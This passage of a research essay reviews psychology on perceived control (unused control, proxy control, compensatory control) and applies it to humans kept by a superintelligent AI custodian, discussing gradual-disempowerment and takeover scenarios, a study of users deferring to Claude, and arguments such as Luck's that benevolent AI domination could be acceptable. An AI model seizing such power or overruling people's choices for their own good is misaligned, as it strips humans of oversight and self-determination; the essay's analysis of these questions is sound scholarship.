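Suzanne Miller proposed an explanation, the minimax hypothesis, in *Controllability and Human Stress* (1979). People who control something unpleasant believe that relief depends on their own response, which they can count on to limit how bad things get. People without control have to rely on something less dependable, so they have no such guarantee.

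Suppose a woman rates the noise at 5 out of 10 and would press the button if it reached 8. The button means she won't have to endure more than an 8 for long, whereas without it she would have to worry about a 10. If the noise stays at 5, she never presses the button and hears the same noise she would have heard without it, but she has less to fear.

The hypothesis fits the evidence on waiting. Miller found that people were less aroused while waiting for an unpleasant event if they could control it, even when people without control could predict it equally well. Potential control seemed to help in the same way, though she warned of weaknesses and gaps in the studies. *Effects of actual and potential stressor control* (Carr and Wilde, 1988) later reported two experiments in which control reduced physical signs of stress beforehand, even though predictability was the same with and without control.

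Miller's account fits Glass and Singer's result less neatly. Their volunteers did the puzzles and proofreading after the noise had ended, when they had nothing left to fear. To explain the difference in performance, the account needs a further assumption, such as that people who had worried less during the noise had more energy left.

### Other explanations

*The effects of actual and potential stressor control* (Carr, 1985) divides the theories into those that attribute the benefit to the information control provides and those, like Miller's, that don't. Information is a poor explanation for why an unused button helps. People know that silence will follow when they press the button, but if they leave it alone, they can't predict the next burst of noise any better than anyone else.

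Predictability can still help by itself, as it did for Schulz's retirement home residents. In an experiment that varied control and predictability separately, either was enough to prevent people from performing worse after noise. But predictability doesn't explain why the button worked.

It is also possible that the volunteers with the button were being cooperative. The experimenter had asked them for a favour and given a scientific reason for it. Someone who has agreed to put up with a noise for the sake of research may feel like a partner in the project and try harder at the next task. Asking another group for the same favour without giving them a button would test this.

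Physical measurements help somewhat here, because people can't easily sweat less to please an experimenter. Perlmuter and Monty describe a 1964 experiment in which Stotland and Blumenthal told people they would take a series of tests and let half of them choose the order. The palms of those who chose became less sweaty than those of the others. Obedience probably doesn't explain that result or Carr and Wilde's, but it could still explain some of the persistence at the puzzles.

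A fourth explanation is that the button changed what the noise meant to people. Suzanne Thompson argued in a 1981 review that people's reactions to an event depend largely on whether they think they can endure it. Miller's hypothesis gives one reason they might think they can. Thompson's explanation is broader, since people can also see an event as bearable because they can distract themselves or think it serves a purpose. It is also harder to test, because almost any benefit can afterwards be attributed to a change in meaning.

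### Four kinds of control

Thompson's review sorted control over unpleasant events into four types and compared their effects before, during and after the event. The dental examples are only illustrations.

| Type | Example | Before | During | After |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Behavioural | You can make the dentist stop | Usually less anxiety | People tolerate more, but don't reliably feel less pain | Fewer aftereffects |
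| Cognitive | You can turn your mind to something else | Helps | Helps | Helps |
| Information | You know how the drill will feel | Mixed | Mixed | Mixed |
| Retrospective | You believe you know why you needed the filling | Does not apply | Does not apply | Mixed |

Glass and Singer's button is an example of behavioural control, and their result matches the top row. Cognitive control had the most consistent benefits, although it does not change the event. Someone with no power over their surroundings could still have it.

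### Pain

Later evidence suggests that control can reduce pain after all. In *Will it hurt less if I believe I can control it?*, researchers randomly assigned 64 healthy men to painful electric shocks that they either could or could not control. The men without control felt 1.43 standard deviations more helpless and found the shocks 1.03 standard deviations more unpleasant. They also rated the pain 0.58 standard deviations more intense, which would put the average man without control above about 72% of the men with control.

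In *Controllable and uncontrollable stress in humans*, ten volunteers heard 100-decibel noise on two days, once with control over it and once without. When they lacked control, they were tenser and unhappier, and also had more of a hormone that drives the body's stress response.

Neither experiment tested whether control helps people who don't use it. Unused control might do less good, since Glass and Singer found no difference in how people's bodies adapted. But leaving a button alone takes no effort, and *Personal Control and Environmental Stress* (1986) cites studies in which the effort needed to exert control helped to explain how the body responded.

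The amount of control may matter too. Sherrod, Hage and colleagues (1977), in *Effects of personal causation and perceived control*, compared people who could start a noise, stop it, or do both. Their subtitle states their conclusion, "the more control, the better".

### Patients who hold the means of relief

Many hospitals let patients give themselves painkillers after surgery by pressing a button on a pump that limits how often they can do so. A 2015 Cochrane review found that these patients had somewhat less pain and were more satisfied than those who got their painkillers from staff. They also used slightly more of the drugs. Since patients do press the button, they may benefit from getting the drug when they need it rather than from the feeling of control.

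A 2004 study of phobia treatment tested unused control more closely. Powers, Smits and Telch had people who feared enclosed spaces spend time in a small chamber. Some were told they could open a window, unlock the door or talk to the experimenter, but only if they really needed to. Nearly all the people treated without these aids recovered well, compared with fewer than half of those who had them available. Among those who had the aids, using them made little further difference.

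An escape route may have taught people that they were safe only because they could get out. But when Sy and others ran a similar experiment in 2011, people improved whether they used the aids or merely had them available, and the researchers described this result as a failure to replicate the harm. Potential control could still comfort people while stopping them from learning that they don't need it.

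Since 1997 Oregon has allowed doctors to prescribe drugs that some terminally ill people can take to end their lives. About two thirds of those who got a prescription have died by taking the drugs, and many of the others died of their illness without using them. Supporters of the law often argue that having the option is a comfort in itself. That is plausible, and Miller's hypothesis would predict it, but counts of prescriptions and deaths can't confirm it.

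### A veto that nobody uses

Suppose the tenants in a block of flats can veto any change to the heating but haven't done so in twenty years. They may feel safer for having the veto, like the volunteers with Glass and Singer's button, even though having the button made no difference to the noise. The tenants may also be warmer, because an owner who expects a veto won't propose switching the boiler off at night. In that case, the veto affects the heating without anyone using it.

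The comfort depends on the tenants believing the veto would work. Glass and Singer's volunteers only had to trust an experimenter for one session, and a button that did nothing would have had the same effect if nobody pressed it. The tenants have to trust the owner for decades. If he never proposes anything they dislike, they never find out whether he would respect a veto. They would have more reason to trust him if they had seen the tenants next door use their veto successfully.

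The veto must also cover something important, since an empty choice gave Langlois and colleagues' students no sense of control. Cramer and Perreault (2006), in *Effects of Predictability, Actual Controllability, and Awareness of Choice*, asked 285 students to write their year of birth with either two digits or four. The students felt more control over how long they would spend on a dull task if the format affected the time, even if they hadn't realised that they were making a relevant choice.

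People may not need much influence to feel that they have some. Cramer and Perreault describe an earlier experiment in which students put 24 cards into a machine to shorten an unpleasant noise. Students who could affect the outcome with 6 of the cards felt about as much control as those who could affect it with 18, and more than those who could not affect it at all. A veto over a few questions might therefore make the tenants feel nearly as much in control as a veto over everything. Under Miller's hypothesis, though, it matters which questions they can veto, since a veto over the colour of the lobby would not limit how bad things could get.

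Finally, the option has to remain open. Perlmuter and Monty gave students a list of words and let them choose which word to learn with each one. Students who chose learned faster than those who were given the same pairs. But when the experimenters replaced the chosen words with new ones, the students who had chosen learned more slowly than students who had never had a choice. Even when they later got their own words back, they did no better than the students who had never had a choice.

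Perlmuter and Monty attributed the harm to frustration or reactance. When the replacement came a day later, the harm disappeared and the students benefited from having chosen. Losing a few words on a list is trivial, though. Stroebel's monkeys became severely distressed when he moved their lever out of reach, even though they no longer needed it.

An option can also become unusable in practice while it still formally exists. If the owner raises the rent of anyone who votes for a veto, the tenants still have the right but may not dare to use it. A right to leave depends on having somewhere to go, so a tenant who can end her lease at a month's notice has no real exit if the same owner controls every other flat in the city.

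## Can a powerful agent acting for people give them a sense of control?

People can exercise control by getting someone else to act for them, which the psychologist Albert Bandura calls proxy control. For example, a tenant who can't move out may still get her boiler mended by asking the caretaker. *Self efficacy mechanism in human agency* (Bandura, 1982) describes people who would rather not control something themselves, and who seek "some influence over those who wield influence and power". Most people do this all the time, through doctors, lawyers and plumbers, but people under a custodian would have to do it for everything that mattered.

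Proxy control differs from personal control, in which the tenant mends the boiler herself, and from collective control, in which all the tenants press the owner to replace it. But it still requires her to have some influence over the caretaker. If the caretaker mends the boiler just as promptly when she doesn't ask, asking makes no difference (its ΔP is zero), even if her flat stays warm.

She may still have something that ΔP misses. If the caretaker knows her tastes and would have left the boiler off had she preferred a cold flat, the temperature depends on what she wants, though not on anything she does. It is hard to say whether that would feel like control. She would notice this dependence mainly when her preferences changed.

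### What it costs

Bandura thought that people who rely on proxy control, where someone else acts for them, get less practice, so they become less able to act for themselves and need the other person more. They also have only "a vulnerable security that rests on the competencies and favors of others". A tenant who relies on a caretaker, for example, is in trouble if the caretaker is incompetent or takes a dislike to her.

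In Avorn and Langer's study, nursing home residents got worse at a jigsaw after staff helped them with it, which is a small example of the first drawback. Bandura also describes research by Langer in which people performed worse at skills they already had when a very confident person was present, or when they had a subordinate role. Bandura suspected that they had lost faith in their own ability, but said the mechanism was still unclear. If the effect is general, people living alongside a superintelligence might do badly even at things they are still able to do well.

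Personal control has drawbacks too. It can take years to learn a skill and constant work to keep it up, and whoever makes the decision gets the blame. Bandura points out that most laboratory experiments leave these drawbacks out, because pressing a button to stop a noise takes no skill and carries no risk. That helps explain why nearly everyone in those experiments prefers to have the button.

### When people prefer to hand control over

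In 1989 the psychologist Jerry Burger reviewed cases in which people reacted badly to being given more control. They may dislike being responsible for the result, fear failing in front of others, or know somebody who would do the job better.

Suzanne Miller, who proposed the minimax hypothesis, tested the last of these with colleagues. They led some volunteers to believe they were better than another person at coping with a threat, and others to believe they were worse. The volunteers could deal with the threat themselves or leave it to the other person. Bandura reports that those who thought they were better kept control and those who thought they were worse readily gave it up. The people who gave it up were protected without having to do anything, while the people who kept it did the work and worried about failing.

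The minimax hypothesis predicts this, since people should leave the job to whoever can better limit how bad things get. If a volunteer expects to stop six shocks out of ten and thinks her partner would stop nine, handing over the job cuts the shocks she expects from four to one. By that reasoning, people should hand almost everything to a superintelligence they trust.

Another experiment suggests that fear of failing has its own effect. *Changing the World and Changing the Self*, a 1982 article by Rothbaum, Weisz and Snyder, describes people who had a choice that really affected the outcome but lacked the information to choose well. Having the choice made them more stressed and lowered their self-esteem, but it did neither when the experimenters told people that nobody expected them to do well.

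People may also want less control over a serious decision than they think they will. In 1992 Degner and Sloan reported that 59% of 436 people newly diagnosed with cancer wanted their doctors to choose the treatment. Among members of the public, 64% thought they would want to choose their own treatment if they got cancer. The two groups may have differed in age or other ways, so illness might not explain the whole gap.

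However, these people had a say in whether to hand over control. A patient who tells her doctor to decide has chosen to do so, and she can usually change her mind. The results are therefore weaker evidence about people who never had the choice.

### Sharing in someone else's power

Rothbaum and colleagues argue that psychologists are too quick to call passive people helpless. In their terms, people exert primary control when they change the world to suit themselves. If that fails, they may turn to secondary control, adapting to the world in one or more of four ways.

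| Form of secondary control | What the person does | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Predictive | Expects little, to avoid disappointment | A hostage's parent refuses to believe in a release until it happens |
| Illusory | Treats luck as an ally | A gambler thinks he was born lucky |
| Vicarious | Identifies with someone powerful | A fan feels proud when his country's hockey team wins |
| Interpretive | Finds a meaning in what happened | A man paralysed in an accident decides it was for the best |

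There is good evidence that people do some of this. In one study of 29 people paralysed in accidents, all had asked "Why me?" and all but one had found an answer. Rothbaum and colleagues also count it as interpretive control when children come to think less of a toy that an adult has forbidden. This resembles the rationalisation Laurin and colleagues later studied.

The vicarious form matters most here because it needs no influence over the powerful person. A believer may feel strong because God is strong, and someone under a custodian might take pride in what the custodian achieved. In this secondary form of control, people want the association for its own sake. Rothbaum and colleagues distinguish it from flattering a powerful person to get something, which is an attempt at primary control.

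Their best evidence comes from children. In a 1963 experiment by Bandura and others, children imitated an adult who controlled the rewards more than they imitated one who competed for them. In another study, children tended to copy the picture preferences of whichever parent was dominant. They did so even when they knew their parents would never find out, so they can't have been trying to please them.

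But copying a dominant parent doesn't show that a child feels more in control. Rothbaum and colleagues concede that the experimental evidence for vicarious control is mostly indirect and that they need reports from people who feel it. They also cite the psychoanalyst Erich Fromm, who thought that submitting to a greater power relieves the feeling of powerlessness only for a while and leaves people more dependent.

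It is also doubtful whether this is control in the ordinary sense. A sensible hockey fan doesn't believe his cheering in front of the television affects the score, so he has no perceived control over it, only pride and a sense of belonging. Rothbaum and colleagues say the name isn't crucial, but it matters for a custodian, because people could feel great pride and still know that nothing they did made a difference.

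### God and government

Aaron Kay and colleagues took the idea further in their theory of compensatory control. They proposed that people who feel less in control of their own lives compensate by believing more strongly that something else, such as God or the government, is in control. *God and the Government* (2008) reports five studies. In the experiments, people who were made to feel less in control expressed more belief in a controlling God or defended their political system more. In a comparison of 67 countries, support for government control was higher where people felt less control over their own lives. In the last experiment, people overestimated their personal control more when the researchers cast doubt on such outside systems.

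The best-known experiment asked people to describe something pleasant that had happened to them recently. Some wrote about an event they had controlled completely, and others about one they had no control over. They then rated how likely it was that God, or some other nonhuman entity, was in control of events. Those who had recalled having no control gave higher ratings, but there was no such difference when the questions described God as a creator rather than a controller.

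In *Compensatory control and religious beliefs* (2018), Hoogeveen, Wagenmakers and colleagues, with Kay as a co-author, repeated this experiment with 829 participants in two countries. They point out that the original had only nine people per group, which gave it at most a 17% chance of detecting the effect, even if the effect was as large as later research implied. The table gives the new participants' average belief in a controlling God on a seven-point scale.

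| | Recalled having control | Recalled having no control |
|---|---|---|
| Netherlands (438 people) | 2.76 | 2.55 |
| United States (391 people) | 3.20 | 3.37 |

The Dutch difference was the opposite of what was predicted, and the American one was tiny. After adjusting for how religious people were, Hoogeveen and colleagues calculated that the Dutch results were about five times as likely if there was no effect as if there was one, and the American results about eleven times as likely.

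Seven earlier tests, mostly small and all part of studies with other aims, favoured the effect on balance, but their results varied widely. The new, larger experiment should count for more because its methods and analysis were fixed in advance. FORRT's replication database entry, *God and the government*, lists it as a failure. Neither the entry nor the experiment covers support for governments, so that part of the theory still rests on weaker evidence.

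Compensatory control may still be real. Describing one pleasant event is a weak way to make someone feel powerless, and a person who lost their job or their vote might react quite differently. In the United States, people who generally felt less in control of their lives did believe more in a controlling God, though in the Netherlands they didn't. Hoogeveen and colleagues had suggested beforehand that the Dutch need God less as a source of control because their welfare state is stronger. The American link could also run the other way, since people who think God directs events have a reason to rate their own control as low.

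The theory's main experiment also doesn't show whether powerful agents can make people feel in control. It measured how strongly people believed in a controlling God, but not whether believing made them feel better or less powerless.

### People who defer to AI assistants

Some people already let an AI make decisions for them. *Who's in Charge?* (Sharma, McCain and colleagues, 2026) analysed 1.5 million conversations that people had with the AI assistant Claude during one week in December 2025. Sharma and McCain work at Anthropic, which makes Claude. The researchers used other Claude models to classify the conversations. On a test set, over 95% of the models' ratings were within one level of a human's on a four-level scale.

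They call people disempowered to the extent that their beliefs about reality are false, their value judgments are not authentically their own, or their actions go against their values. This definition has little to do with ΔP. A prisoner who sees his situation clearly and acts on his own values is not disempowered by this definition, although he controls very little. A sailor who has GPS but can no longer navigate by the stars is not disempowered either, though Bandura would count the lost skill as a drawback of relying on others.

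Since a transcript rarely reveals somebody's real values, Sharma and colleagues mostly measured the potential for disempowerment. For example, they counted an AI confirming a user's belief in a government plot as potentially distorting the user's beliefs, whether or not it actually did. They also looked for signs that the harm had happened, such as the user expressing regret.

| What the classifier found | Share of conversations |
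|---|---|
| Severe potential to distort beliefs | 0.076%, or about 1 in 1,300 |
| Signs that beliefs had been distorted | 0.048%, or about 1 in 2,100 |
| Signs that users had acted against their values | 0.018%, or about 1 in 5,600 |

These rates are low, but an assistant with 100 million conversations a day would have about 76,000 of the kind in the first row. About 8% of conversations about relationships and lifestyle had at least moderate potential for some kind of disempowerment, compared with less than 1% of those about software. Actual harm is probably more common than the table shows, because few people come back to tell an AI that they regret taking its advice.

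Some users treated the AI as an authority, most often as an expert or mentor, but some called it "Master", asked its permission for everyday decisions and told it that it knew better than they did. Part of this was role play, and the classifier also made mistakes. The second most common pattern it flagged was users making the AI call them master. Still, among conversations with at least a moderate potential for disempowerment, signs of actual harm were more common when users treated the AI as an authority.

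In a separate set of conversations that users had chosen to rate, they gave a thumbs up more often than average to those with moderate or severe potential for disempowerment. They also rated conversations above average when they seemed to have adopted false beliefs, presumably because they didn't know the beliefs were false. But ratings were well below average when users had acted against their own values, often because they already regretted it. Sharma and colleagues don't know how the same users would have rated a less directive answer, and users who rate conversations may not be typical.

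None of this measures how much control the users felt they had, but the messages they regretted sending are suggestive. Some users asked the AI to write a message to a partner or relative, sent it, and then said things like "it wasn't me". They had proxy control over the wording, because the AI did what they asked, but the result didn't feel like their own act.

### What proxy control seems to need

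An agent probably can't give people much sense of control unless it responds to their wishes, they trust it and they can dismiss it. For example, a patient with a good family doctor can tell the doctor what she wants, trusts the advice and can go elsewhere if she stops trusting it. The evidence for each of these three conditions is uneven.

Miller's experiment tested trust in the other person's skill but didn't vary whether that person meant well. Bandura thought people depended on both. Kellogg Insight's *Government or God?* (2010) describes later research by Kay and others in which people whose faith in the stability of either God or the government was shaken turned to the other. This suggests that people look for a protector they can rely on, though it doesn't show that finding one makes them feel in control.

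Schulz's retirement home experiment comes closest to testing responsiveness. Residents who decided when students visited did about as well as those who were only told when the visits would happen. But the groups were small, and Schulz measured residents' health and mood without measuring how much control they felt the students gave them.

None of these studies tested whether being able to dismiss the agent affects people's sense of control. Claude's users could close the window and cancer patients could ask for another doctor, but nobody compared them with people who couldn't. The power to dismiss an agent may matter more than the other two conditions because it gives the agent an incentive to meet them. If tenants can sack their caretaker, he has a reason to listen even if he dislikes them. Otherwise they depend on his goodwill. An experimenter could give two groups the same capable assistant,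 let only one group switch it off, and ask both how much control they felt they had.

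## What do these findings predict for people kept by a superintelligent custodian?

People could not remove a superintelligent custodian from power, no matter how well it listened to them. They would have food, medicine and safety, but would depend on its goodwill for all of them. Writers on AI have described several ways people could end up in this position and several forms it could take, and the research on control predicts different outcomes for each.

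### How people could end up in custody

Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues (2025), in *Gradual Disempowerment*, describe a route that needs no coup:

1. Governments, markets and cultures mostly serve people today. This is partly because people vote and choose what to buy, but also because these systems can't run without human work.
2. AI becomes better and cheaper than people at most of this work, so companies and states that go on relying on people fall behind.
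3. A state that lives on taxes from AI companies has less reason to please its citizens, as some oil-rich states already do.
4. If the state then supports the people who have lost their jobs, it gains power over them just as they lose power over it.

Kulveit and colleagues describe two possible outcomes: relative disempowerment, in which people stay rich but lose nearly all their influence, and absolute disempowerment, in which they struggle to meet even basic needs. Relative disempowerment looks much like kind custody, except that there may be no single custodian, only a great many AI systems and institutions that nobody steers. Kulveit and colleagues think the loss of influence could plausibly end in human extinction, and nothing in their account keeps people comfortable, so custody would stay kind only if something else kept it that way.

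*AI Takeover and Human Disempowerment*, by Bales, distinguishes three ways AI could disempower people. They are dominated if AI has illegitimate power over them, incapacitated if they can no longer build good daily lives, and disenfranchised if humans no longer influence the course of civilisation. People could be disenfranchised without being incapacitated. Bales imagines them running a flourishing Earth while AI systems settle the rest of the galaxy without consulting them, and leaves open how bad that would be.

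People under a custodian would always be disenfranchised. They would also be dominated, at least in the sense that the custodian could overrule them at any time. Whether they were incapacitated would depend on how it treated them and how much of daily life it let them control.

### Five ways custody could vary

A superintelligent custodian could treat people harshly or kindly. *AI Aftermath Scenarios* (Conn, 2017) summarises twelve futures from a book by the physicist Max Tegmark. In one, people kept by a "zookeeper" AI feel like zoo animals and lament their fate. In another, everybody knows that a "benevolent dictator" AI enforces strict rules, and most people approve. Aaronson and Barak, in *Five Worlds of AI*, imagine AIs that act like benevolent gods and provide unlimited abundance. People's feelings in such scenarios are invented, so the scenarios are useful for describing the options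 but are not evidence about wellbeing.

Custody could arrive in a week or over several decades. A sudden takeover would remove many familiar freedoms at once, which is when Brehm's theory predicts the strongest reactance. In the gradual version that Kulveit and colleagues describe, people hand over one task at a time because each handover helps them, so there may never be an obvious moment to resist. There are already faint signs of this drift. Among conversations that Claude's users gave feedback on, Sharma and colleagues found that potentially disempowering ones became more common over time, though they don't know why.

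People might also not know they have a custodian. Tegmark's "protector god" intervenes only in ways that preserve people's feeling of control, and hides so well that many doubt it exists. *AI-Mediated Self* (2026), a review of research on how AI affects people's sense of self, distinguishes material autonomy (real authority over decisions) from perceived autonomy (the feeling of being free). Hidden custody would remove people's material autonomy but might leave their perceived autonomy intact.

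The custodian might or might not leave people local control. *Reframing AI Loss of Control* (2026) argues that human control comes in degrees and exists on several scales, starting with individuals' control over their own lives. A very capable AI might have little reason to interfere at that scale because, as Bales points out, it would gain little from human labour and have little to fear from human anger. But an AI with unlimited ambitions might repress people to prevent even minor interference, and an AI that cares about people might step in if it thinks they choose badly. *Positive Alignment* (2026), a paper on designing AI to help people flourish, asks what should happen when an AI's view of someone's long-term good conflicts with what that person wants. A custodian that always trusted its own view could end up making even small daily choices for people, such as what they eat.

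Lastly, the first generation would remember running their own affairs, and people born later would not.

### What each mechanism predicts

The last column of the table rates the evidence for each mechanism in the conditions where researchers studied it. Nobody has tested any of them under anything like custody.

| Mechanism | Prediction | Where it applies most | Evidence |
|---|---|---|---|
| Default passivity | Long suffering makes people passive and fearful unless they can control it | Harsh custody | Strong in male rats, limited in people |
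| Reactance | People get angry and try to win back what they lost, but the anger fades once custody seems permanent | Sudden and known custody, first generation | Good for ordinary laws and bans, mixed on when people give up |
| Universal helplessness | People stop trying to influence the large questions but don't think less of themselves | Known custody in which everyone is equally powerless | Mixed, from short experiments |
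| Earlier mastery | People keep trying for longer, and may also miss control more | First generation (later ones might give up sooner in a crisis) | Good for persistence in male rats, thin in people |
| Unearned reward | People are slower to start working for things if the provision stops | Kind custody, especially later generations | Weak: small effects in pigeons, none in students told they were always right |
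| Unused control | A veto or a way out comforts people who never use it | Custody that leaves people a veto they trust | Fair for short bursts of noise, none for decades |
| Proxy control | People feel some control if the custodian does as they ask, but they lose skills | Kind custody that responds to requests | Weak, and nobody has compared agents people can and can't dismiss |

The row with the best evidence covers harsh custody, but almost anyone could predict without an experiment that harsh custody would make people miserable. The evidence on kind custody is much weaker, and the row on earlier mastery supports opposing predictions.

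The findings on unused control don't apply neatly to a custodian, because it holds all decisive power by definition and any veto it granted would last only as long as it chose to respect it. People might still take comfort from such a veto if the custodian had honoured it for generations.

### Kind custody with wide local control

If the custodian decided everything about weapons, energy, borders and new technology, but let people choose their own homes, partners, meals and hobbies, people's actions would still affect their daily lives. Nothing in the research suggests that they would become helpless like Seligman and Maier's dogs, which could do nothing to stop the electric shocks they were given.

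The most useful comparison is with people who already live without having to work. Four Google DeepMind researchers wanted to know how people might fare if AI did most of the work. *Work, Wellbeing, and Choice* (Chan, Bales and colleagues, 2026) reviews studies of retired people, the unemployed, lottery winners, citizens of the Gulf states and spouses who depend on their partner's income.

Retired people mostly do well. In large American surveys, over 90% are satisfied with their lives. In one study that followed people through retirement, wellbeing hardly changed for about 70%, fell and then recovered for about 25%, and improved for about 5%. The study found no group whose wellbeing fell and stayed low, but it included only people who lived at least about eight years after retiring.

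Unemployed people have much lower wellbeing than people with jobs, even after researchers allow for their lower income. But some studies find that they feel about as good from day to day, because they have more leisure, while being much less satisfied with their lives. So researchers could reach very different conclusions about the same people depending on whether they measured mood or life satisfaction.

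Chan and colleagues think choice explains much of the gap between the two groups. Between 20% and 30% of retired people feel they were forced to stop working. They are in worse physical and mental health than those who chose to stop, even after researchers adjust for income and earlier health. Some may feel forced because they are unhappy, rather than the other way round, but the finding is still a bad sign for the first generation under a custodian that took over without asking.

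Social expectations also affect wellbeing. When unemployed Germans reached the age at which they counted as retired, their life satisfaction rose significantly, although their income and daily routine had hardly changed. They seem to have suffered partly because they had been expected to have a job. A British study found that unemployment hurts less when a person's partner, or many people of the same sex in their region, are also out of work.

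This is better evidence about shared powerlessness than the laboratory experiments on universal helplessness, because it concerns a serious, lasting loss. It supports the prediction that losing power along with everyone else would be easier to bear than losing it alone. But Chan and colleagues also mention that losing a job raises the risk of death more where local unemployment is high, so sharing a misfortune may make people feel better about it without making it less dangerous.

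Even people who don't need to work often want to. In American and Swedish studies, 85% to 89% of lottery winners kept working, including many who had won millions. A custodian could let people work but might make their work pointless by doing everything better, though this may matter less than it seems. Older people who volunteer benefit from as little as an hour a week, and benefit more if they feel appreciated. People could still appreciate each other's cooking, teaching and company, however good the custodian's was.

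Most likely, people's daily mood would change little, and many in the first generation would be less satisfied with their lives for some years. Their children would probably mind less. This is a guess, but it is based on evidence from large groups of people who permanently lost something important.

### Custody that also runs daily life

Suppose the custodian also decides when people get up, what they eat and where they live, because it is better than they are at judging what will keep them well. These people would live much like the residents of a strict nursing home, but with better food and no visitors from outside.

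These findings most clearly predict that people kept by a superintelligent custodian would lose abilities, as Avorn and Langer's residents did with the jigsaw. Chan and colleagues report a similar effect on a much larger scale. Rohwedder and Willis used differences between countries' retirement policies to separate the effect of retiring from the effects of age and illness, and found that early retirement caused a significant drop in cognitive ability. Retired people still shop, cook and manage money. If the custodian did most of that for people too, their abilities would probably decline further.

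Their mood is harder to predict. Schulz's experiment with student visitors suggests that a good timetable could replace some choices. But people seem to accept restrictions more readily when nothing reminds them of the restrictions. Being unable to choose breakfast may therefore be harder to accept than having no say over energy policy, because people would notice it every morning but can forget about energy policy for months.

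A custodian might avoid this by giving people exactly what they would have chosen. Research on mothers suggests that this could help. According to Chan and colleagues, mothers' wellbeing depends less on whether they have a job than on whether their situation matches what they want. In one study, mothers who stayed at home but wanted to work had adjusted worst, behind even those who worked because they needed the money and would rather have been at home.

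Perfect provision would therefore satisfy people who want good meals, but not people who want to cook. To satisfy them too, the custodian would have to let them cook, which means giving back some local control. If it gave everyone as much say as they wanted, it would no longer be running their lives.

People who stayed unhappy under a custodian would have no way to leave. Chan and colleagues cite a study in which having their own income helped women leave unhappy marriages but did not make happy wives more likely to divorce. So the ability to leave matters a great deal to a minority and hardly shows in the behaviour of everyone else. Average happiness could be high while a few people were miserable for life.

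People would probably do worse under this kind of custody than if they kept wide local control. Nursing home experiments, retirement studies and the finding that infant monkeys grew up bolder when they could earn their treats all suggest this, but none of them shows how much worse people would do.

### How far the evidence can stretch

Laboratory sessions lasted minutes or hours, and nursing-home programmes mostly lasted weeks or months. Most experiments used shocks, noise or unsolvable problems, which a kind custodian would spare people. The volunteers also kept control of everything else in their lives and knew they could soon go home.

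Losing control of the world may also not hurt people much because almost nobody controls it now. If a citizen has one chance in ten million of casting the deciding vote in an election, the ΔP of her vote is 0.0000001. Under a custodian it would be 0, a difference nobody could feel. People with so little control over elections don't generally show learned helplessness. They get on with their jobs and families, over which they have plenty of control.

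This is a good argument, but it covers only what one person can do alone. Ten million voters who change their minds together can replace a government, so the ΔP of their joint action is close to 1, and a custodian would reduce that to 0 as well. Kulveit and colleagues add that even people who never vote benefit from collective leverage, because states need workers, taxpayers and soldiers. An AI with automated police and weapons would not have to worry, as a dictator does, about whether the army will obey.

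People may feel better because they belong to a group that could act, even if they never act themselves. The unused button in Glass and Singer's noise experiment suggests this, but each volunteer had their own button, so the experiment didn't test shared power. No study has taken collective power away from a whole population while leaving everyone's private life alone. A kind custodian would do exactly that, so this is probably the largest gap in the evidence.

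Permanence could make things better or worse. Retired people usually adjust within a few years, and resentment of new laws fades once they are in force. Chan and colleagues, however, describe a study of Danish workers whose plants closed. Their death rate was 79% higher than expected in the year they lost their jobs and still 11% higher 20 years later, despite Denmark's generous welfare. Experiments that last an afternoon can't detect such harm. But those workers had lost income and status as well as control, and most of their neighbours still had jobs.

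Having nowhere to turn outside the custodian's control may matter most when the terms of people's care change. Citizens of the Gulf states have long had well-paid government jobs, and public employees in Arab countries report being happier than private employees. After oil prices crashed in the 2010s, governments cut subsidies on necessities, people protested, and the authorities often responded with repression. Chan and colleagues take this as a warning about dependence. Even so, Gulf citizens could appeal to human officials and might hope for a different ruler one day, while people under a custodian could do neither.

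Chan and colleagues think the main weakness of their comparison is that it comes from modern industrial societies, where people expect each other to work. A society that had lived under a custodian for a century might have different expectations. This limits how far the negative findings about unemployment apply, and it limits the positive findings about retirement equally, since people often enjoy retirement as something they have earned.

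### The hopeful reading and the gloomy reading

*Freedom, AI and God* (Luck, 2024) quotes Apple co-founder Steve Wozniak's remark about superintelligent AI, "We want to be the family pet", and defends something close to that view. Luck accepts that even a friendly superintelligence would dominate people, but argues that this need not be bad if it left them as much freedom as it could and interfered only when that was right. Luck points out that many people would like a good God to exist, although nobody could overrule God, and that children would be worse off if their parents couldn't dominate them. Luck doesn't claim that people are like children, and isn't confident that a superintelligence would be so benevolent.

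The psychology can strengthen the case that people would live well under a kind custodian. It would not give them shocks like those in the learned helplessness experiments, and they would have no reason to feel like failures, since everyone would be equally powerless. They would probably come to accept the restriction because it would be as certain to last as any restriction could be. They would still control the things they think about most, and they would have more time for those things and less illness. Their grandchildren would find elections as remote as most people now find feudal lords.

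Sparrow (2023) argues in *Friendly AI will still be our master* that "the pets of kind owners are still pets". Sparrow follows the philosopher Philip Pettit, who holds that people are free only if nobody has the power to interfere with them at will, so they are unfree even under an owner who never uses that power. Most of this argument is about freedom rather than happiness, and people could be content but unfree. But Sparrow also predicts that their lack of freedom would affect how they feel and act. They might live in fear that their luck would run out, flatter the AI to stay in its favour, and struggle to plan while worrying about how it would respond.

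Miller's minimax hypothesis supports the prediction about fear, because people without control have no guaranteed limit on how bad things can get. The fear would probably fade, though, if the custodian behaved well for decades. Flattery would be easier to prevent than fear. People flatter when it gets them favours, just as nursing home residents wait for help when waiting gets them company. If the custodian treated everyone equally well whatever they said to it, flattery would have a ΔP of zero, and people would soon stop flattering it. Planning would be difficult only if the custodian were unpredictable, and a kind one could publish its rules and keep to them.

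Sparrow's predictions are plausible for a moody or secretive custodian and much less so for a steady one. But Stroebel's monkeys were distressed at losing a lever they no longer needed, which is a reason to doubt that comfort is enough for those who once had control. People might also make peace with custody by ceasing to care about things that used to matter to them, which would look like contentment on a questionnaire. Meanwhile, they would lose the skills and persistence they would need if the custodian failed or changed its mind, and their children might never acquire them.

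Both readings could be right about the same population. People might be cheerful for two hundred years, then prove very bad at looking after themselves in their first week without help. Yearly surveys of how they felt would show only the cheerfulness. To learn how well they could look after themselves, someone would have to withdraw the help for a while and watch what they did, and only the custodian could arrange that.

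## Do people overestimate their control, and are they happier for it?

People who kept making small choices under a kind custodian and getting good results might think they had more control than they did. The illusion of control is the belief that you influence an outcome when you don't. Many psychologists have thought that most people have this illusion and that it makes them happier. These two claims need separate evidence, because people could overestimate their control and be no happier for it.

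### Lottery tickets

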